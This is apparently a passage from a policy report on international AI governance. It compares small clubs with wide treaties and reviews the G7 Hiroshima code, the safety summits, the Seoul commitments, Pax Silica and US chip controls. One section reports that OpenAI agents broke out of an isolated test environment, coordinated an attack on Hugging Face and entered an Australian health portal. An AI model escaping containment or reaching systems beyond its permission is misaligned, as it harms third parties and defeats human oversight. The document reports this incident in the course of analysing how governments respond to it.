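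The day after the launch, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI. Many analysts doubt that a global standards body would have much effect without American and Chinese support. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He argued that the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable under existing law, including laws against hacking (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He is right that using existing law would be quicker, but it would leave the decisions with the EU and the United States, and most of the 20 countries are outside both.

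### A smaller group with companies in it

Seven weeks later, a smaller group went further. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six countries that signed a declaration in Paris: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had signed the September call. Ten AI companies also signed the Paris declaration, including OpenAI, Anthropic, the French developer Mistral and Canada's Cohere.

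The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut down systems that go badly wrong. The official text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. In practice, the signatories also bypassed the US government, which did not sign. Two of the leading American developers did sign, so six countries without much computing power obtained promises about models being built in the United States.

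These are only promises, however. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the declaration lacked enforcement power. A company that broke its word would lose some goodwill, and companies that stayed out, such as Google and Meta, have promised nothing. The declaration is open to new signatories, but that is easy to offer when signing requires so little of them.

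### Middle powers as a bloc

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a tougher approach for middle powers, which have some economic and diplomatic weight but cannot dictate terms alone. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he argued that these countries should act together because they negotiate from weakness when they deal with a dominant power one at a time. He has since proposed a global body for "technological stability" that would help set rules and limits for AI, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which relayed reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. The article also observed that the countries pushing hardest for global safeguards mostly use AI and do not build it.

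Countries that use AI could bargain as a bloc by making access to their markets conditional. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wants every country to shut its market to companies that fail to meet basic safety requirements. A medium-sized country would find this hard alone. If meeting its requirements would cost a developer 3% of its worldwide revenue, and the country provided only 1% of that revenue, the developer would do better to leave. If ten such countries set the same requirements, leaving would cost the developer 10%, so it would comply.

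The bloc would be fragile, because during a boycott its members' hospitals, companies and armies would have to do without the best models. Each government would be tempted to let the developer back in and leave the others to keep up the pressure, which is the problem Olson described. The Netherlands could make the stronger threat of withholding lithography machines, but American companies supply essential parts for them. A bloc of users is probably strong enough to obtain testing and incident reports, which are a small burden on developers, but not to obtain a limit on training.

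### What happened to five earlier groups

The promise to admit others later has a track record outside AI. The table compares five arrangements that began with a limited number of states. The OECD/G20 tax framework restricts how multinational companies can avoid tax. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group sets conditions for nuclear exports. The Antarctic Treaty reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes, and the Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

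| Arrangement | At the start | Recent membership | How a newcomer gets in | Its vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD/G20 tax framework | Just over 40 countries wrote the 2015 package | 147 | Accepts four minimum standards from the package | Equal in later talks |
| Financial Action Task Force | 16 members in 1989 | About 40; more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the standards | Must be economically important and pass a review | Full for members, none for the rest |
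| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 7 states in 1975 | 48 | Needs every member's consent | Full, including a veto |
| Antarctic Treaty | 12 states in 1959 | 58, of which 29 have a vote | Any UN member may accede | Only with substantial research in Antarctica |
| Montreal Protocol | 24 states and the European Community signed on the first day in 1987 | 198 | Ratifies the treaty | Full |

All five groups grew, which supports the prediction that small groups widen. But these are well-known survivors, and a sample that included failures such as the investment agreement would support the prediction less. The Antarctic Treaty and the Montreal Protocol also gave other states a right to join from the start, so neither restricted membership as a club would, though the Antarctic parties restricted voting much as a club would.

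### Following a rule without a vote on it

The FATF shows most clearly that states may have to meet a group's standards without being members. The G7 set it up in 1989, and it issued its first recommendations a year later. In 2000 it listed 15 countries and territories that it considered uncooperative, including Russia and Nauru. Both changed their laws and came off the list. Russia became a full member in 2003, though the other members suspended it in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine. Nauru is not a member, but it has to meet the same standards because it belongs to a regional body. That body can send a delegation to the FATF's meetings but has no vote on the final decision.

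The FATF has no troops and cannot fine a country, so its power comes from banks and investors, who become wary of places on its lists. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country is placed on the list for closer monitoring. Few governments can ignore a loss of that size, which is why the FATF has obtained commitments from almost all of them, though only about a fifth have a vote.

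The tax framework is formally more generous. Countries that joined from 2016 onwards take part in later negotiations as equals, but they must first accept standards that the OECD and G20 countries had already written. In 2021, 136 of the 140 members agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals, while Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka did not. In June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main parts of the tax. The full framework, which by then had 147 members, adopted the exemption in January 2026 as part of a larger package. Any member could formally have objected, but the G7 had already settled the central point.

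Some of the late joiners had already looked for another forum. African states led a campaign for a UN tax convention, and in November 2023 a committee of the General Assembly voted by 125 to 48 to begin work on one, with most rich countries against. The United States walked out of the negotiations in February 2025. This is the sort of rival process that Adan warned about. It started even though the original club had admitted new members, because many governments did not think their seats gave them enough influence.

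States that joined the Antarctic Treaty after its 12 original parties can vote only while they do substantial research in Antarctica, for example by running a station or sending an expedition. The original parties keep their votes regardless. Poland was the first newcomer to qualify, in 1977. India and Brazil got votes in 1983, the same year Malaysia raised the question of Antarctica at the UN, complaining that a few countries were running a continent that belonged to everyone. Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011 and still had no vote more than a decade later.

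The Nuclear Suppliers Group treats new members as equals. It decides by consensus, so every member has a veto. China joined in 2004, almost thirty years after the first meetings, and has used its veto to keep India out since India applied in 2016, on the ground that India has not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. France, a founder of the group, did not join that treaty until 1992. The group granted India an exemption in 2008 that gave it access to nuclear trade, so India has most of the practical benefits of membership but no part in writing the rules.

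India's experience also suggests that giving newcomers full votes can make a group harder to join. If every member has a veto, each admission adds a government that can refuse the next applicant. The same thing has happened under the Antarctic Treaty. Canada has been a party since 1988, but Russia and China have held up its application for a vote.

### How late joiners changed the Montreal Protocol

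The Montreal Protocol is the best example of late joiners changing the rules. Under the 1987 text, two-thirds of the parties could tighten the limits on a chemical if they accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption of controlled chemicals. That gave rich countries, which used most of the chemicals, control over any change. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years to comply, but China and India stayed out.

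China and India were planning to make many more refrigerators, and the chemicals they would have used could have offset much of what other countries had cut. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. The fund would have $160 million for its first three years, or $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

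The London meeting also changed the voting rule. Tightening a limit now needs two-thirds of the parties, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. A tighter limit applies even to parties that voted against it. A developing country therefore gives up the right to refuse, but its group can block any change that most of its members oppose. A separate committee runs the fund, with seven members from developing countries and seven from the others.

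The trade ban on non-members also helped, much as Nordhaus's tariff would. But the parties agreed on the ban in 1987, and China and India stayed out until the parties offered the money and the new voting rule. This suggests that the penalty alone was not enough to bring in countries of their size.

### When founders share their votes

Three conditions made it easier to admit new members in these five cases, though that is too few cases to prove much. The first was a fixed test for joining. The Montreal Protocol, the most open arrangement, required states only to ratify the text. Where members judge each applicant, as in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a quarrel with one member can keep a state waiting for years. The second condition was money, which helped poorer countries comply, and the third was that the founders needed the newcomers.

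The last condition probably matters most, but founders may need different things from newcomers. They seem to give newcomers real influence when the newcomers can refuse without much harm to themselves. The FATF's founders needed other countries to comply, and financial pressure got them compliance without sharing votes. Montreal's founders also needed compliance from China and India but could not compel it, so they offered money and a share of control. The Antarctic parties needed acceptance more than compliance, and they gave India and Brazil votes when the UN was becoming interested.

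A fixed test would be fairly easy to write for AI. A state might qualify if it legally required testing before release, kept a register of large groups of chips, reported serious incidents and admitted inspectors. The G7 has no such procedure for earning a seat. But the test would need frequent revision as the technology changed, and whoever revised it could exclude applicants again. Applicants would be safer if a revised test applied equally to existing members. The French exception in the Nuclear Suppliers Group shows that this is not automatic.

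Money would have to serve a different purpose than it did in Montreal's fund, which paid countries for the cost of giving something up. A limit on frontier training would require most poor countries to give up almost nothing at present, since nobody there is close to reaching it. They want access to models, computing power and training for their own people. The Montreal fund's larger budget for its first three years works out at $80 million a year, in the money of the time. Even the UN experts' lower estimate for help with skills, data and computing is more than four times that, though still small for a group of rich governments. But the Montreal fund's donors had a clear reason to pay, because every refrigerator factory it converted also protected their own citizens. A data centre in Malawi would be valuable to Malawi but would do much less for the safety of the countries that paid for it.

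The founders of an AI group would need China and the chokepoint states from the start, and perhaps a few others that may host enough computing power to matter, such as the United Arab Emirates. They would have little immediate need for most other states, but that will change as dangerous capabilities become cheaper to develop. Biological design tools may already be cheap enough to make wide membership necessary. A group that dealt with those tools would need it almost at once, while one that dealt only with the largest training runs might manage without it for years.

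A strong position in chips therefore makes a small group more likely to succeed, but it also makes the group more like the FATF, which can get outsiders to comply without giving them a vote. Waiting for the founders to need everyone else would take too long if the forecasts of rapid progress are right. Newcomers to the Antarctic Treaty got their first vote 16 years after it took effect, while Amodei was worried about the next 6 to 12 months.

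Outsiders would do better if the founding text gave them a right to join and a say in later changes. The Montreal parties did this in 1990, and the Intelsat founders did it in part by promising to renegotiate. The United States and China would have little reason to offer these terms to countries they don't need. The Netherlands and South Korea could demand them as a condition of taking part, but they would be using up their bargaining power to get votes for other countries.

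## What the G7 code and the safety summits have achieved

The G7's Hiroshima process and the AI safety summits both began with a small group of governments and then sought wider support. Neither has a penalty like the FATF's lists or the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. Governments and companies make public promises, and the organisers hope that fear of embarrassment will make them keep those promises until legislators pass laws on AI.

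### How the Hiroshima process works

G7 leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in the city in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. In October they issued guiding principles and a code of conduct, and in December their digital ministers endorsed the Comprehensive Policy Framework. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describe the framework's four parts: an OECD study of opportunities and risks, twelve principles for everyone who builds or uses advanced AI, the code of conduct for developers, and joint projects on topics such as labelling AI-generated content.

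The code turns eleven of the principles into more detailed instructions. Developers should, for example, test their systems before and after release, publish what the systems can and cannot do, protect them against theft and share information about incidents. The code applies to "the most advanced AI systems", a phrase vague enough to stay current, but which also lets a company decide that its own products don't count. The code sets no level of danger at which a developer must stop.

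In March 2024 the G7 ministers met in Trento, Italy, and asked the OECD for ways to monitor the code's "voluntary application" by organisations, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects from risk testing to information security. Companies answered in their own words and at any length, and the OECD published the results.

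Japan also set up a Friends Group in May 2024 for countries that support the principles. It started with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members, and now has 57 countries and one region. Joining does not give a country a vote on G7 texts. China has dismissed the G7 as an "elite club", according to CSIS's *Advancing the G7's Relationship with Africa through AI*.

### Which companies have reported

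By 30 November 2026, the OECD's public list contained 60 reports from 44 organisations, 25 filed in 2025 and 35 in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed in both years. Google almost certainly did too, because the list has one unnamed American entry in each year and Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026) includes Google among the first year's reporters.

Meta, xAI and Mistral have never filed. Amazon filed in 2025 but not in 2026. Fayston Preparatory School, in South Korea, has filed twice.

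No Chinese developer appears on the list either, but Chinese developers were not eligible. Bogen and colleagues explain that a reporting organisation had to be based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI or a state that had formally adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China is none of these, so DeepSeek could not have taken part.

The only consequence for a company that doesn't report is being left off the list. In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version of the questionnaire and named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete it, including Mistral and Amazon (OECD, 2026). About 20 of them had done so by the end of November. The OECD had asked for reports by 1 September to include them in its next analysis, but it will now use those that arrive by 15 January 2027, according to its *Inside AI risk management*.

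A company faces little risk from filing a poor report. When the scheme began, OECD staff planned to check that companies had answered every question and that their links worked, but not whether the answers were true, according to Inside Global Tech's *OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices* (2025). The OECD now states in its disclaimer that it does not review or verify anything before publication, and that a listing does not certify that a company follows the code.

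The first reports were also hard to compare. Anthropic's ran to 10 pages and Microsoft's to 60. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. When researchers at the University of Tokyo suggested ranking or scoring the reports, the companies they interviewed objected. The new version has more tick-box answers, which should help readers compare participating companies.

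Encouragement from a host government seems to increase the number of organisations that report. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France chaired the G7. Most of the ten are small firms, and one is the Paris transport operator RATP. France's only leading model developer, Mistral, was not among them.

### The G7 summits of 2025 and 2026

The G7's interest in the subject has been inconsistent. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) found that the leaders who met in Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025 mostly ignored frontier AI. Their statement on AI was about prosperity, and its main projects were a competition to speed up the use of AI in government and a plan to help small businesses adopt it. The leaders did pay attention to technology more broadly. The G7 Research Group (2026), which tracks what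 the leaders promise, classed 47% of the summit's commitments as digital.

A year later, in Evian, France, the leaders had lunch with the heads of the main AI companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asked the leaders for an American-led coalition to set the rules. Hassabis proposed a "U.S.-led standards body" working closely with other democracies. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, preferred an international forum with shared testing standards and expert reviews, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition*. Carney reportedly accepted that the United States could lead.

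The companies would gain from the proposal, since one set of standards is cheaper to follow than seven. The proposal would also put the government that hosts most of them in charge of judging them. Other leaders had a new reason to be wary of this, because Washington had cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's newest models days earlier. The talks at Evian included a "trusted partners" scheme to restore some of that access, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

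Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that the G7 accept the offer but bring governments and civil society into the drafting and attach penalties. It used the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as its model. Banks help enforce the FATF's standards, and an AI body would need others to do the same, perhaps the governments and companies that buy access to frontier models. Many of these buyers would be reluctant to give up the best products.

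The leaders did not adopt either version. In the G7's *Leaders statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), they tasked their finance ministers and central bank governors with assessing frontier AI's effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs. The G7 Research Group thought Evian's digital commitments had more substance than those made at Kananaskis the year before, which is probably true, though Kananaskis had set a low standard.

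The digital ministers had met in Paris less than three weeks earlier. They agreed to keep discussing a mutual understanding of how to assess AI risk, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*. So three years after Hiroshima, the seven governments did not have a common method for the risk assessments they ask companies to do under their code.

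### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The safety summits produced more specific promises than the G7 did, at least at first.

| Summit | Governments behind the main text | Their main undertaking on safety | New promises from companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU, including the United States and China | Cooperate on research into severe risks | Let some governments test models before release |
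| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 states and the EU, without China | Work towards shared risk thresholds in time for the next summit | Publish thresholds, and stop if they cannot keep a model's risks below them |
| Paris, February 2025 | 62 states, the EU and the African Union, including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom | General support for safe and trustworthy AI | Nothing comparable |
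| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 states and two international organisations, including the United States and China | Voluntary cooperation on trustworthy AI | Share data on how people use AI, and test models in more languages |

At Bletchley the signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident. China's signature was an achievement in itself. But China was not part of the separate agreement on testing models before release, which a smaller group of governments made with several leading companies.

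After a year of diplomacy, companies and governments made promises with deadlines at the Seoul summit. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credits the regular meetings with this, because each host could ask participants to have something to present at the next one. Companies agreed to present their safety policies in Paris. Governments agreed to develop proposals by then on what level of risk would count as severe, but the Paris summit produced no agreed thresholds.

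The French hosts broadened the programme to include jobs, innovation and culture. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the meeting that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The closing statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. *The G7 and the future of AI governance* (Chan and Alden, 2025) reports that the United States refused to sign it because it feared stifling innovation, and that the United Kingdom also refused, citing national security. Chan and Alden thought it was too early to see a deep split in the G7.

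The United States did sign in New Delhi, because the text committed its signatories to little. Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, said at the same meeting that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

### Why the promises became weaker

The table seems to support the case for small groups. As the number of signatories roughly tripled, the promises went from setting thresholds for dangerous models to testing in more languages. Velasco and colleagues had warned before the Paris summit that a wider agenda might bring in many more companies and draw the summits into broader technology debates, such as those over social media. They wanted to split the summits in two, with a core group of leading AI states and companies for advanced AI and a broader meeting for everything else.

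The G7's record suggests that crowded meetings were not the main reason the summits lost interest in frontier safety. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, also lost interest in 2025, although its membership had not changed. It returned to the subject in 2026, with the same members, after new models had alarmed cybersecurity officials.

The change of government in Washington explains the timing better. The Biden administration had backed the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit and revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day. His officials wanted fewer rules, so they would have raised the same objections at a smaller meeting in Paris.

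Attitudes had changed elsewhere too. Shamir and Khullar note that in 2025 the EU withdrew a proposed AI liability law, and that the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Each host also set its summit's agenda. France wanted investment, and India wanted AI to be useful and affordable in poorer countries. Widening the summits probably made some difference by giving more governments a reason to put development first, but four summits are too few to separate that effect from other causes.

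The strongest promises at Seoul also came from companies, and the number of companies that made them did not depend on how many states attended. The value of those promises depended on whether the companies would keep them.

### What became of the Seoul promise

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. The original signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, the Chinese developer Zhipu and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a policy setting out the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable unless the company reduced them. The companies also promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

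METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in 2025, including ten of the original sixteen signatories. Mistral, Zhipu and IBM were among the signatories that had not produced one. xAI met the deadline with a draft and promised a final version within three months, but missed that date and published it in August.

Most of the published policies list abilities that would call for stronger protection, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. But each company chose its own thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them, so two companies could release equally dangerous models and both claim to have met their commitments.

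The summits had no secretariat or panel to judge whether a company has kept its commitments, and nobody else has that job. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but did not publish details of the safety tests until weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and the matter went no further.

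Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 affected the central part of the promise. In 2023 the company had been the first to publish a policy of this kind, and had pledged to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, four days after the New Delhi summit closed, relies instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports. Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

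If a new model crossed a threshold and the company could not reduce the danger enough, the Seoul text would require it to stop. The new policy would let it continue if a rival was close behind, which is usually the case among frontier developers. The Seoul text made no exception for competitive pressure, which is what most tempts a company to break such a promise.

Anthropic's position is defensible, because if the most careful developer stops alone, the others carry on and the world may be no safer. OpenAI had reached a similar view in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. So two of the leading signatories have made some of their caution depend on what their rivals do.

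Olson's theory would predict this free-riding. If a club held all the leading developers to the same threshold, none could justify continuing on the grounds that a competitor might not stop. The Seoul signatories accepted the threshold in principle, but no government promised to enforce it.

### The network of safety institutes

The network that grew out of the Seoul summit works on the narrower problem of how to test models so that scientists in different countries get comparable results. Its members ran their first joint exercise around the San Francisco meeting in November 2024, using a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download. In later exercises, they tested models in about ten languages, then tested AI agents for leaking private data, committing fraud and attacking computers.

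These exercises showed that test results can depend on details such as how testers translate a question or how long they let an agent work. They are useful groundwork for any later agreement, because a limit on dangerous capabilities means little if two laboratories get different results for the same model. But the exercises did not determine whether a company could release a model.

Access to the newest models before release depends on arrangements between individual institutes and companies. The American and British institutes tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Kenya is also a founding member of the network, but membership gives it no right to examine those models. The American institute could not have blocked either release, because the companies had given it access voluntarily.

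In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety." The United Kingdom coordinates the network. The United States had already renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network's new name describes its work quite accurately and may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in.

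### What the clubs did after the attacks of 2026

*'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Hugging Face confirmed the attack on its computers in July 2026. OpenAI later described agents that broke out of an isolated test environment and coordinated the attack with each other. This was close to the kind of danger the summits had set out to discuss, and it came from a company that had signed at Seoul and reported under the Hiroshima code.

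The Australian case tested the code's request that developers share information about incidents. An OpenAI agent got into the health portal in June. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a department's generic address, according to Global News' *G7, G20 working on 'pragmatic' approach to AI regulation, minister says*. The company may not have known about the breach until it reviewed its agents' activity. Even so, neither the code nor the institutes' network, of which Australia was a founding member, had given OpenAI a designated contact for reporting the breach.

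That September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that governments needed something like the Cold War "red phone" and that members of the G7 and G20 were talking. The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, three months after Hugging Face's confirmation. Jiji Press's *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reported that they discussed how to share information and respond quickly to cyberattacks involving advanced AI, and agreed to consider common methods for assessing risks. The chair's statement mentioned a high-level group of experts as one option, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026).

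Three months is quick for diplomacy, but the ministers had agreed only to consider measures. By then the United States and China had agreed to open their own incident channel. The summits could do even less, because the series had no permanent staff and its next meeting, in Switzerland, was not due until 2027. The institutes' network could offer better tests, but it has no power to investigate a company.

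The OECD's reports give some idea of how well companies are prepared. Of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September, 26 build or use AI agents. Twenty of those have specific ways of identifying the risks, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Only eight described looking at the whole system, including the tools and other computers an agent can reach. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that checking the whole system is important.

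The White House moved faster with the American companies. In September it persuaded Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, to sign a voluntary accord. They agreed on dates on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of the year they are to hire outside auditors to monitor the safety of their models, and they aim to have a committee of each company's board review compliance by 31 January 2027. Nobody can force them to do this either. But Meta and xAI, which have ignored the G7's questionnaire for two years, have at least given their own government dates. If they meet them, the information will go first to Washington and not to the countries where their agents might do damage.

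### Whether voluntary promises become law

Defenders of the code and the summits say that critics expect the wrong thing of them, because governments often write voluntary rules first, find out what works and then legislate. CSIS reported that officials who worked on the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and Japan's guidelines for business had privately stressed how much the G7's 2023 talks helped them. This is some evidence that the talks mattered, although people who take part in negotiations tend to describe them as useful. Of the three texts, only the AI Act still imposes binding duties. Trump revoked the executive order, and Japan's guidelines were always voluntary.

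The code also overlaps considerably with European law. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, compared the new Hiroshima questionnaire with the AI Act and its code of practice. Two of its staff reported in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* that EU requirements covered the subject of 80% of the questions, and that 58% of those (46% of all questions) matched strongly or partly. But the OECD revised the questionnaire in 2026, after the EU had finished both texts, so the match cannot show that the G7 influenced them. Hersey's *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (2025) found companies citing EU legislation in their Hiroshima reports, so EU law clearly had some influence on reporting under the G7 code.

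The Seoul commitments are a better case. Velasco and colleagues wrote that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on the summits' commitments. Under the final version, from July 2025, developers of the most powerful models should write a safety framework, define the levels of risk they would accept and go ahead only if a model stays within them. This is very close to what the companies had promised in Seoul. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue for breaking those duties.

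OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the European code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Anthropic is therefore still committed in Europe to a version of the promise it loosened in its own policy. Under the European code, as under the Seoul commitments, developers set their own levels of acceptable risk, so how much this restrains Anthropic depends on the Commission.

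In California, the other example, a voluntary practice became law in under two years. A state law in force since January 2026 requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report the most serious incidents within 15 days. Legislators noted in the text that such frameworks were already an industry practice among major developers, but that not all of these developers disclosed enough. The law now binds Meta and xAI, whatever their view of the G7.

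However, California's law left out the hardest part of the Seoul promise, the commitment to stop, which remains up to the companies. A developer must explain its thresholds, but it may change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore legally rewrite its policy less than two months after the law took effect.

Both laws also come from places with unusual leverage. The EU has a market of about 450 million people, and most of the leading developers are in California. Kenya's government could copy either law, but it would need far more than the text to make OpenAI comply. Kenya would benefit if companies applied their European safeguards everywhere. They may do so because it is simpler, but they would be free to stop.

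## Whether control of chips gives control of AI

States that hold the chips can apply a different kind of pressure from the EU and California, by refusing to supply anyone who breaks a rule. Pax Silica includes many of these states, and in November 2026 the United States extended its own chip controls further than ever. How much control over AI this gives them depends on what they have agreed to do with the chips and how long developers elsewhere will need those chips.

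### What Pax Silica commits its members to

By April 2026, Pax Silica had eleven signatory states. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) says they were chosen mainly for what they could contribute. Japan and South Korea make semiconductors, for example, while Australia has minerals, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have energy and money to invest. After a summit in Washington in June, the group had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Ten of the 24 countries, including all the founding signatories, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November.

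Neither of the group's two main texts limits what a member may develop. The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* is about supply chains, investment and fair competition. It lists "frontier foundation models" among the technologies members should work on together, and it calls for cooperation to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". A member could train an extremely dangerous model without breaking its commitments, as long as it kept the model away from its adversaries.

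In the San Francisco Declaration, the members seek to protect ports, power supplies and data networks, as well as technologies whose theft would help a hostile state or whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could endanger the members. The word "misuse" is the closest the text comes to a safety rule, but the version in Tulsa Today includes no test for misuse and no related duty.

The members also resolved to set up working groups on five proposed subjects: policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs", and the security and resilience of AI. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reported that delegates discussed what the groups could deliver within six months. The security group could in principle take up the danger of AI systems that escape control. It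 may instead concentrate on protecting models from attackers, which the Emirati delegate discussed at the retreat with the president of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company.

Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, has presented it as a way to secure supply chains in a race that the United States would win. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published those remarks. At the June summit he argued that governments should not approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*.

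The members have not agreed on which goods to withhold from outsiders either, and a penalty like Nordhaus's tariff would need at least that agreement. The San Francisco Declaration contains no common list of controlled technologies and creates no binding export controls against China, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 pointed out in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). It also provides no money and allocates no production, according to Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”*.

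A list would be hard to negotiate. Key4biz reports that Brussels had reservations about the declaration's vague definitions and its possible effect on the EU's freedom to regulate. French critics went further and called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Tao, 2026, *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*). For now, any chip embargo depends on each member's own law, and American law matters most.

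### The American rule on rented chips

American law already required a licence to sell the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in somebody else's data centre, for example in Malaysia. On 15 November, the day the ten states signed their declaration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to close this gap. The agency said it wanted to bring controls on remote access into line with those on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect four days later.

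Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains how it works.

1. A supplier wants to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world.
2. The supplier has to find out whether the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
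3. If it will, the supplier needs a licence.

If the data centre's operator refuses to provide the information, officials presume that the supplier knew of a restricted customer, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Officials decide on licence applications case by case. Operators that already serve such customers on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

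American export law can reach a data centre in Malaysia because it also covers goods that other countries make with American technology. TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but the United States still claims the right to decide where they go and how their owners use them.

A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At full speed, they would need about 15 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most the MIRI draft would allow in any training run, and about 42 years to perform 10²⁷. Real training runs are slower, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The rule therefore leaves Chinese companies enough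 rented power to train medium-sized models but not to compete at the frontier. Renting 700 chips in each of ten places would not help much, because the rule counts data centres together if their operators link them to work as one.

The rule exempts computing power that only runs commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a website shows its users. To use the exemption, a company has to submit information to BIS. The agency will then find it hard to tell from outside what a data centre's chips are doing.

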